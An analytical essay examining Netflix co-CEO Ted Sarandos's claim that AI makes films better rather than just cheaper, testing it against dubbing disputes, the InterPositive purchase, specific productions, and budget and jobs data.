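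Briefly's *How Netflix thinks AI can help it fight off rivals* quotes Sarandos as saying that AI can be useful for editing and production, but those words came from Business Insider's reporter, who wrote them outside quotation marks. Readers may also be remembering Elizabeth Stone's line about empowering storytellers and not replacing them, which comes from Netflix's announcement of the deal.

"Still requires" is a weaker claim than "cannot replace". It describes what good films need now, and leaves open how many writers, actors and technicians they need and for how long.

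### Why Netflix pays for human dubbing

Sarandos's most detailed example was dubbing. He said it was "a lot cheaper to use AI", but that without a human performance it "actually runs down the quality of the production". According to gmt8press, he based this on extensive A/B tests, which compare how different groups respond to different versions of something. Viewers who disliked a dub turned it off immediately. Neither account gives figures from the tests.

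This is the best evidence for Sarandos's argument, because he admits that AI would save money and explains why Netflix would still lose by using it. But it holds only while AI dubbing is worse than human dubbing. In gmt8press's version, Sarandos also said that AI might improve, and that human dubbing actors would have to accompany and train it.

Fontana (2026), in *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, reports that many German voice actors had already been refusing to work for Netflix since January because of a new contract clause. The clause lets Netflix train AI on their dubbing sessions without paying them extra, and Netflix won't cast anyone who rejects it. Magdalena Montasser, who dubs Jenna Ortega in *Wednesday*, explained on TikTok why she had joined the boycott. Another actor replaced Peter Flechtner as Hopper in the animated series *Stranger Things: Tales from '85*.

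Netflix told the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that it had no plans to automate voices without explicit consent. The German actors' union BFFS had negotiated protections with the company and thought actors would keep control, while the dubbing actors' association VDS backed the boycott. Fontana pointed out that nobody had explained why Netflix wanted free training rights if it didn't intend to fully automate dubbing.

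Sarandos may well have meant his praise of voice actors. But if a good dub depends on performance, a company would most like to train on recordings of good performances. The actors would then be helping to fix the weakness in AI dubbing that currently protects their jobs. German law protects a recognisable voice, and in August 2025 a Berlin court ruled against a YouTuber whose AI narrator sounded like Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis. But a model trained on hundreds of actors could produce a new voice that resembles none of them, and Fontana notes that this might not violate anyone's rights.

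### Lines recorded months after the shoot

Sarandos was more enthusiastic about using AI to replace a few lines in a finished scene. Productions often need an actor to return after the shoot and re-record a line in a studio, in time with the picture. He predicted that filmmakers would be able to recreate some of these lines "without having to call everybody back and redo everything", and said this would "help make a better film". He didn't say whether InterPositive's software would do this.

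A generated line improves the film if the actor is on another continent and the editor would otherwise have had to leave a muddled line in. If the actor would have come in for an afternoon to record it again, the generated line can hardly be better than hers, and the production mainly saves time and money. By Sarandos's own account of dubbing, the generated line might be worse.

Sarandos could reply that a dub replaces a whole performance, while a missing line may be six words long, and that the software can imitate the actor's voice using the rest of the film. That seems reasonable for a routine line such as "He's in the garage," but less convincing for a murder confession. Under the union contract, the actor would normally have to agree to a substantially new line anyway.

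### The same argument since 2024

Sarandos had been saying similar things for two years. *Netflix CEO says AI won't replace writers or take your job* (Confino, 2024) quotes his May 2024 interview with the New York Times, in which he said that AI wouldn't take people's jobs but "the person who uses AI well might". He also said he didn't believe an AI program would write a better screenplay "than a great writer". This left open how AI might affect other writers, who write most television.

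Sarandos's 2024 line about jobs is blunter than anything he is quoted as telling Politico. Executives often repeat it, as Confino notes, and they usually mean it as encouragement to learn the tools. But it also implies that somebody loses a job. If one editor using AI can do the work of two, she takes her colleague's job and the company employs one editor instead of two.

Also in 2024, he said on Rob Lowe's podcast that AI was "a creator's tool, not a creative tool", according to TVBEurope. He expected the winners to be "people who create, not companies who create". Netflix bought InterPositive less than two years later and reserved its software for productions Netflix works with.

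On an analyst call in April 2025, Sarandos responded to James Cameron's suggestion that AI could halve the cost of making films. He said there was "an even bigger opportunity to make movies 10% better", according to Slashdot's *Netflix CEO Counters Cameron's AI Cost-Cutting Vision*. He had probably used the comparison before, because the headline of a Deadline report that seems to date from July 2024, copied on dline.pages.dev, includes "10% better" and "50% cheaper".

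Three months after answering Cameron, Sarandos told analysts that AI could make films and series "better, not just cheaper", and spoke of "real people doing real work with better tools", as *Netflix's Ted Sarandos Says AI Will Make Movies and TV "Better, Not Just Cheaper"* reports. In October 2025, he said Netflix was "not worried about AI replacing creativity", according to EMARKETER's *Netflix bets on AI to power ads, search, and storytelling*.

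In April 2025, Sarandos described better quality as a bigger benefit than lower costs, and by July Netflix expected both. His comment to Politico is the hardest to take literally, because Netflix would obviously care about a tool that made the same series for half the money. He probably meant that savings can't make up for a film nobody wants to watch. That fits a later interview in New Delhi, where he said a cost saver was "fine" but wouldn't change anything by itself (Moore, *Netflix Co-CEO Ted Sarandos Talks AI*).

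### Few people answered the interview

Sarandos's AI remarks seem to have drawn very little response, and no union or well-known filmmaker appears to have replied publicly. Business Insider's article was friendly and opened by saying that Sarandos doesn't think "AI slop" will rule entertainment, although "slop" was the reporter's word.

His earlier statements had annoyed people more. The A.V. Club's *Netflix's CEO on AI* described the idea that AI is only a tool as a familiar story from the studios. It argued that tools can do harm, citing the corridor fight in *Oldboy*, where the hero's weapon is a hammer. Pajiba's *Netflix CEO Gives Nonsense Answer About the Threat of AI* objected to his comparison of AI with older technology and said that "no one is using A.I. in hopes of improving a piece of art".

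Pajiba went too far. A director who uses AI to save a scene she would otherwise have to cut is trying to improve her film, whatever Netflix's financial interest. But some directors don't want the help. Fortune (2026) reports that Guillermo del Toro, who made *Frankenstein* for Netflix, said while promoting it in October 2025 that he'd "rather die" than use generative AI. If AI is a creator's tool, del Toro should be free not to use it, but Sarandos isn't quoted as promising that.

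### What if the cheaper version is just as good?

Sarandos's argument depends on viewers noticing the difference between AI and human work. Viewers switch off a lifeless dub, so Netflix has a good reason to pay an actor. But nobody switches off a film because software, rather than an artist in Mumbai, removed a stunt wire. When the results look the same, concern for quality gives Netflix no reason to prefer the artist, so it will use the cheaper method.

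His argument therefore protects leading actors very well, and screenwriters fairly well, since viewers can tell when a plot is dull. It does almost nothing for people whose work is meant to go unnoticed, including most rotoscoping and cleanup artists.

A better show can also employ fewer people. Suppose each episode of a series costs $10 million, including $1 million for 40 artists who clean up the footage. With a new tool, 15 artists can do the same work for $400,000, and the producer spends the other $600,000 on extra days with the cast. Netflix has made something better on the same budget, as Sarandos said it should, but 25 artists have lost their work on the show.

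It would also be hard to check whether Netflix was meeting Sarandos's standard. Netflix can measure a 50 per cent saving from its accounts, but there is no obvious unit for "10 per cent better". It can test two dubs of the same episode on different viewers, but it is much less likely to make a whole film twice, with and without AI, to see which version people finish. An executive justifying a tool to shareholders would find the savings far easier to demonstrate than the improvement, even if she cared more about the improvement.

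### Could competition protect the budget?

The best reply in Sarandos's defense is that competition would stop Netflix from simply keeping the savings. Cherry (2026), a media lawyer, argued in *What Netflix's acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking company really shows*, published the day after the announcement, that media companies are in a war for attention and keeping viewers is harder than winning them.

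Two streamers might each be spending $100 million on a fantasy series when AI cuts the cost of making the same series to $80 million. If one keeps the $20 million and the other spends it on bigger battles and a better cast, viewers will probably switch to the second. The first then has to spend its savings too, so both end up with better series and roughly the same budgets as before.

Fortune puts Netflix's content spending at $16.2 billion in 2024 and up to $20 billion in 2026. Sarandos later said that savings from AI would "likely" go into more content, according to The Decoder's *Netflix's 300 AI productions show how fast the technology is spreading*. Most of the growth in spending must have causes other than InterPositive, which Netflix had owned for only a few months. But the growth makes it harder to believe that the company's main plan is to spend less on films.

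However, competition protects total spending without guaranteeing anyone's share of it. Netflix will spend the money wherever it attracts the most viewers, which could mean a famous actor, a licensed series or a live boxing match. Netflix is also under less pressure to spend while it keeps InterPositive's software to itself. Unless its rivals find something equally good, Netflix could keep part of the saving without falling behind.

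### What happened in animation

Sarandos also told the New York Times that people in entertainment had fought every advance in technology, including home video and computer animation, and that each one had eventually made the business bigger. In the Deadline report, he said that animation "didn't get cheaper, it got better" when it moved from hand drawing to computers, and that more people work in it now than ever.

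Home video isn't a very useful comparison, because video cassettes and DVDs gave studios a new product to sell, while InterPositive changes how they make films they would have sold anyway.

Animation is a much better example, and Sarandos is right about its cost. Pixar spent about $30 million on *Toy Story* in 1995 and about $200 million on *Toy Story 4* in 2019, an increase far above inflation. Computers created a lot of new work, since somebody had to build each character as a digital model, give it joints and make its hair move. Audiences got used to the results and expected more. Visual effects could likewise require more work and money if directors' ambitions grow as fast.

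But many hand-drawn animators didn't benefit from the growth. Disney closed its hand-drawn animation studio in Florida in 2004, and an artist who had spent twenty years learning to draw couldn't necessarily become a digital modeller.

Negative cutters may be a closer precedent, since InterPositive's tools mostly shorten existing jobs. After an editor finished a film, a negative cutter cut the original camera negative to match, and the lab printed the interpositive from it. The work required care because a mistake could ruin irreplaceable footage. In the 2000s, studios began finishing films digitally. Films looked at least as good as before and effects departments grew, but negative cutters lost nearly all their work.

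## Does Netflix's own use of AI match what Sarandos said?

The figures Netflix has given for how AI affected a few of its productions measure time, money or minutes of footage. None measures whether the result was better, which Sarandos told Politico was what mattered. He may still have meant it, because time and money are much easier to measure than quality. But testing his claim requires looking at what AI did in each production and what the filmmakers would have done without it.

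### A building collapse in ten days

*El Eternauta* is an Argentine science-fiction series Netflix released in 2025. Its makers wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, but they had already committed their whole budget and had ten days left to finish. According to TheWrap's *Inside Netflix's Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX*, they turned to Eyeline and to Scanline, an effects company Netflix bought in 2021 and later merged into Eyeline. The two teams completed the scene with generative AI.

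Kevin Baillie, Eyeline's head of studio, told TheWrap that his team had budgeted the sequence and that with traditional effects "it would have been like 10x more". Sarandos had told analysts in July 2025 that the team finished it 10 times faster. The conventional method is slow because artists have to build a digital copy of the building, simulate how it breaks, add dust and rubble, and match it all to the filmed street. If the AI version took the full ten days, Sarandos's figure implies that the conventional one would take about a hundred, which is believable.

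Both figures are rough. Nobody made the conventional version, so Baillie was comparing the AI version with an estimate, and he gave neither amount in dollars. He also works for the company that made the scene and was promoting its new brand at the time. Neither man offered evidence about quality, although the filmmakers used the shot, so they presumably thought it was good enough.

Even so, the scene is probably the best support for what Sarandos told Politico. Baillie said the filmmakers' request would have been impossible within the remaining time and budget, so without AI the series would have had no collapse. Netflix therefore spent some extra money to add a scene, rather than saving nine tenths of the cost of one it would have made anyway, and no effects company lost a contract.

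The choice of software fits less well with Netflix's later publicity, because Netflix's best example of AI helping a filmmaker used the sort of software that Affleck presented InterPositive as an alternative to. Baillie said that his division built no AI of its own and used commercial video diffusion models, which turn random noise into moving pictures step by step. He compared the work to a gourmet kitchen that buys its ingredients at the supermarket, because the skill lay in what the artists fed into the models. TheWrap reports that Netflix declined to name its suppliers. Affleck later said that he was uncomfortable with how most existing models were trained.

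### Half the cost of what?

*The American Experiment* is a five-episode documentary in which the actor Martin Sheen voices George Washington and politicians such as Kamala Harris appear (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). On Netflix's earnings call of 16 July 2026, Sarandos said the series had 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, "produced twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options", according to a transcript from the Taiwanese investment site Statementdog (2026, *Netflix, Inc. (NFLX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

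He didn't explain what the previous options were. They could have been conventional visual effects, several hundred people in costume, or scenes licensed from an old film, which would cost very different amounts. "AI-enhanced" could mean anything from real re-enactors with more soldiers added behind them to a battle that software generated almost entirely. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots (wide views that show where a scene takes place) as examples of what AI did in this series and two others.

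Sarandos also said that AI had let the makers expand the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". That is hard to reconcile with AI having saved money. Suppose that conventional battle scenes would have cost $2 million and the AI versions cost $1 million. If the producers would otherwise have paid the $2 million, Netflix saved $1 million and an effects company lost a large contract. If they would otherwise have shown paintings while Sheen talked, Netflix spent an extra $1 million and got a more ambitious series. Some of the 17 minutes may have replaced planned scenes and the rest may have been additions, but Sarandos didn't say how much of the footage was in each group.

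A documentary also has to be accurate. A battle scene can look expensive and still show the wrong uniforms or a crowd three times the real size. Viewers are unlikely to mistake a scene from Washington's time for real footage, so the risk of deceiving them is smaller than in a film about Vietnam. But they may well remember what they saw, and the claim of "half the cost" doesn't show whether a historian checked the scene.

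### What the magician kept back

Affleck's *Animals*, which Netflix released on 9 October 2026, should be the most useful example because he directed it, starred in it and founded InterPositive. But at the Bloomberg conference he would say only that he had used AI "for lots of things".

The A.V. Club quotes Affleck as calling AI "another form of computing", in line with earlier improvements in film technology. GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"* interpreted his claim of ethical use as a contrast with typing in a prompt and seeing what comes out. He gave no costs, times or number of shots in these remarks. He seems to have been more willing to talk by the day of release, when he discussed his uses of AI, among other subjects, with TheWrap in *Ben Affleck on 'Radically' Reworking 'Animals'* (Chitwood, 2026).

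Reviews can't show how well the AI worked. A critic can judge whether *Animals* is a good thriller, but can't judge whether the software relit a scene well without knowing which scene it was. Viewers don't notice a successful repair, so a review that didn't mention AI wouldn't show whether the film used it extensively and well or hardly used it.

Another director has been more specific than "lots of things". GamesRadar+ links to a report that Danny Boyle, who made *28 Days Later*, used "about 30 seconds" of AI in his upcoming Netflix film. That figure alone doesn't show what the AI was used for, and an altered sky would bother most people much less than a generated face.

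| | What AI did | Claimed benefit | Who claimed it | Evidence offered on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *El Eternauta* | A building collapse | About a tenth of the cost and 10 times faster | Baillie on cost, Sarandos on time | None, except that the filmmakers used the scene |
| *The American Experiment* | 17 minutes of enhanced footage | Half the cost and twice as fast | Sarandos | None |
| *Animals* | "Lots of things" | Ethical use in "a very human movie" | Affleck | His own opinion |

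### Three hundred titles

In the July letter, Netflix told shareholders that productions had used generative AI in roughly 300 of its titles in 2026, mostly in post-production. That count covers AI use at any stage from early concepts to final delivery, so a series that used AI to plan a car chase seems to count the same as one with 17 minutes of AI footage on screen. Netflix doesn't give the total number of titles it worked on in the period, so it isn't clear whether 300 is most of them or a small part.

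The three titles Netflix names are more informative. Besides *The American Experiment*, they are *Glory*, from India, and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, a Brazilian series about the 1970 World Cup that presumably needed shots of full stadiums. Baillie had argued that AI would mainly help filmmakers in regional markets with small budgets. These examples fit his argument, as does *El Eternauta*, though Netflix naturally chose cases that make it look good.

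The number is of very little use for judging InterPositive. Sean Diffley, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked on the July call what Netflix had learned from the purchase and what it might save. Sarandos replied that it was "early days" for InterPositive, then talked about generative AI in general. He said Netflix had other tools, including those of Eyeline and its animation lab. He gave the figures for *The American Experiment* in the same answer, but didn't say that InterPositive's software had made the footage. More than four months after paying $587 million for InterPositive, Netflix still hadn't given investors any results they could attribute to it.

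Diffley also asked whether savings would shrink the $20 billion content budget or go into more content and "better compensating talent". Sarandos thought they would probably go into more content, and didn't mention pay.

His reply about the budget is plausible, because he expected content expense to rise by about 10 per cent in 2026, slightly faster than the 8 per cent average of the previous five years. But Netflix forecast that revenue would rise by 13 to 14 per cent, and Sarandos told analysts that the company grows content spending more slowly than revenue. At those rates, content's share of revenue falls by about 3 per cent in a year. This policy is older than the InterPositive deal, so AI didn't cause it. But under this policy, Netflix can put every dollar it saves with AI back into its films and still keep a larger share of its revenue for shareholders.

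### Fewer trips back to the set

Sarandos gave his clearest account of InterPositive in New Delhi, at an event for Netflix's tenth anniversary in India. He mentioned about 300 productions there, as he did on the July call, so the interview probably took place around the same time. According to Moore, he said that a filmmaker could use data from her own film to make a "quick pickup shot in AI as almost like a visual effect". A pickup is a short shot filmed after the main shoot to fill a gap.

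Moore writes that reshoots and pickups typically take up to 20 per cent of a budget. Carpenters rebuild sets, and actors fly back months later, perhaps with hair cut for another role. Sarandos called the software a fail-safe that could keep a production on time and on budget, and said the savings would go into what viewers see on screen.

The 20 per cent is the most that InterPositive could save, and the real saving would be much smaller. A hypothetical $50 million film might spend $10 million on reshoots and pickups. If a quarter of that went on small shots that software could supply, and the software cost nothing to run, the production would save $2.5 million, or 5 per cent of its budget. The other $7.5 million would go on scenes that need new performances, because directors often reshoot when an ending doesn't work or the audience can't follow the plot. Software trained only on the existing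 footage is a poor substitute for actors performing a different ending.

As with re-recorded lines, this use of AI improves the film only if the editor would otherwise have gone without the shot. If the production could have afforded a real pickup, the software mainly saves time and money. Cancelling a pickup day also leaves less work for the lighting technicians whom Sarandos told Politico he still needed.

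He described the AI as "trained in film school, not necessarily trained in everything ever made". By "film school" he presumably meant the footage that Affleck's team shot on a soundstage, so his remark that the tool uses "just the data of the film" can't be literally true. He didn't say whether the company had started from another developer's model.

### Did "better" become "faster and cheaper"?

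Sarandos still makes his argument about quality. In New Delhi he said a cost saver "may be harmful if it doesn't make a better product", which goes further than what he told Politico. In the July letter, Netflix put "higher quality output" ahead of "more quickly and at a lower cost".

Sarandos's use of the figures did change somewhat. In March he brought up speed and savings to play them down, but in July he presented them to analysts as achievements. Some of the difference comes from the setting. In March he was speaking to Politico on a visit to European regulators, who had no reason to care about his effects budget. In July he was answering a direct question about savings from Diffley of Morgan Stanley.

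For at least a year, starting before the Politico interview, Sarandos had made general claims about quality but given numbers for speed. In July 2025, he told analysts that AI could make films "better, not just cheaper", and supported this with the time it took to make the collapse in *El Eternauta*. His emphasis shifted slightly towards time and cost in 2026, but his evidence had always been about time and cost.

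Investors gave Sarandos reasons to talk about savings. Gerut reports that Netflix's revenue growth slowed from 16 per cent in the first quarter to 13 per cent in the second, and that the shares fell by as much as 9 per cent after the July results. She suggested that faster and cheaper production could become central to how Netflix spends its content budget. Until then, shareholders had mostly heard about InterPositive as an expense. Spence Neumann, the finance chief, said on a call in April that Netflix's January forecast had included $275 million of acquisition-related costs, including those for InterPositive and Warner Bros. (Netflix, 2026).

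*Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) reports that, a week before its October results, Netflix announced it would cut nearly 1,000 jobs, about 6 per cent of its workforce, and replace Bela Bajaria with Peter Rice as head of content. Netflix attributed the cuts to "organizational changes", and there is no good reason to blame InterPositive for them. But Bajaria had said the purchase was really about "better", and Rice, who has taken over the software, did not make that promise.

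Netflix could support the promise with data. In the July letter, it defined quality as how much members enjoy and love a title. Greg Peters, the other co-chief executive, told analysts that the company had spent years developing its quality metrics, but he wouldn't describe them because they were a competitive advantage.

Even if Netflix published the scores, comparing titles that used AI with titles that didn't would be misleading, because ambitious series may use more of it. It would be fairer to finish the same scene with and without AI and show each version to different viewers. Sarandos says Netflix has already run such tests on dubbing. Testing a crowd scene or a pickup shot this way would cost very little compared with the price of InterPositive, and would provide the first real evidence of whether AI makes anything better.

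### Viewers and film workers object to different things

The July disclosures brought new complaints. Netflix revealed the count of 300 titles on 16 July, and the $587 million price of InterPositive became news the next day. On 23 July, Salon published Spilde's (2026) commentary *Netflix is turning your brain to mush*. It presented the news, which Sarandos had disclosed in reports to shareholders, as a warning to viewers that AI might already have modified the shows they were watching. Spilde seems to have objected more to the AI than to the price.

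He has a point about how people found out. Netflix's letter named three titles, so someone watching one of the other 297 or so couldn't have learned from it that the show used AI. The total number of titles doesn't help a viewer who wants to avoid generated footage or know how much of it she is watching, though not every viewer needs to know that software removed a wire.

The A.V. Club's October article on *Animals* reflected film workers' concerns more closely. Jarrod Jones wrote that InterPositive does post-production work that "a well-trained employee might otherwise be willing to do" for money and benefits. He was also unsurprised that Affleck would praise his own ethics after selling the company to Netflix. That is a fair reason to be wary of Affleck's motives, but it doesn't show that he did anything unethical in the film.

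Both articles are by journalists, so they are weak evidence of what most viewers or crews think. Moore writes that the mere mention of AI often makes both groups gag, but he presents this as his impression.

The two complaints also need different remedies. A label on each title would help Spilde's viewer but wouldn't give an effects artist her job back. A union contract could protect the artist even if viewers never learned that AI was used.

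Secrecy can hurt artists too. GamesRadar+ mentions an artist on *Resident Evil* who had to deny using AI, and suggests that such accusations aren't always made in good faith. If Netflix confirms that hundreds of titles use AI but identifies only a few, viewers can suspect any shot that looks slightly wrong, including one that an artist painted by hand.

### Did anyone cancel?

Netflix gave no cancellation figures with its July results. Peters told analysts that its member retention was "industry-leading", but he said this the day Netflix disclosed the 300 titles, before anyone could have reacted. The 2 per cent rise in viewing hours that Netflix reported covers January to June, so it also predates any reaction to the disclosure.

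The October results are a better test of whether the criticism drove away subscribers. On 16 July, before most of the criticism appeared, Netflix forecast revenue of $12.86 billion for July to September. Ortutay and Chapman report that it took in $12.87 billion and that profit rose 44 per cent from a year earlier. If many subscribers had left because of the criticism, revenue should have fallen short of the forecast. Netflix's shares fell in October, but Ortutay and Chapman link this to a lower forecast for advertising sales and worries about growth.

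Netflix's revenue figures rule out a mass departure, but a small boycott over AI would not be visible in them. An analyst on the July call put Netflix at about 330 million subscribing households, which works out at roughly $39 of revenue per household each quarter. If 100,000 households had left on the first day of the quarter, Netflix would have lost about $4 million, or 0.03 per cent of its quarterly revenue.

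Sarandos's only figure on how audiences respond to AI comes from another company. In New Delhi he said that a large Chinese producer of micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, had switched to content made entirely with AI and lost 70 per cent of its engagement. Moore doesn't name the company, and the drop could have had other causes, such as weaker stories or too many releases at once. If AI was the cause, the example supports what Sarandos told Politico about still needing writers and actors. It is less relevant to *El Eternauta*, which has human actors and one AI-generated building collapse, or to a close-up relit by InterPositive. Sarandos also limited his claim to the present, saying it "seems to be true for now".
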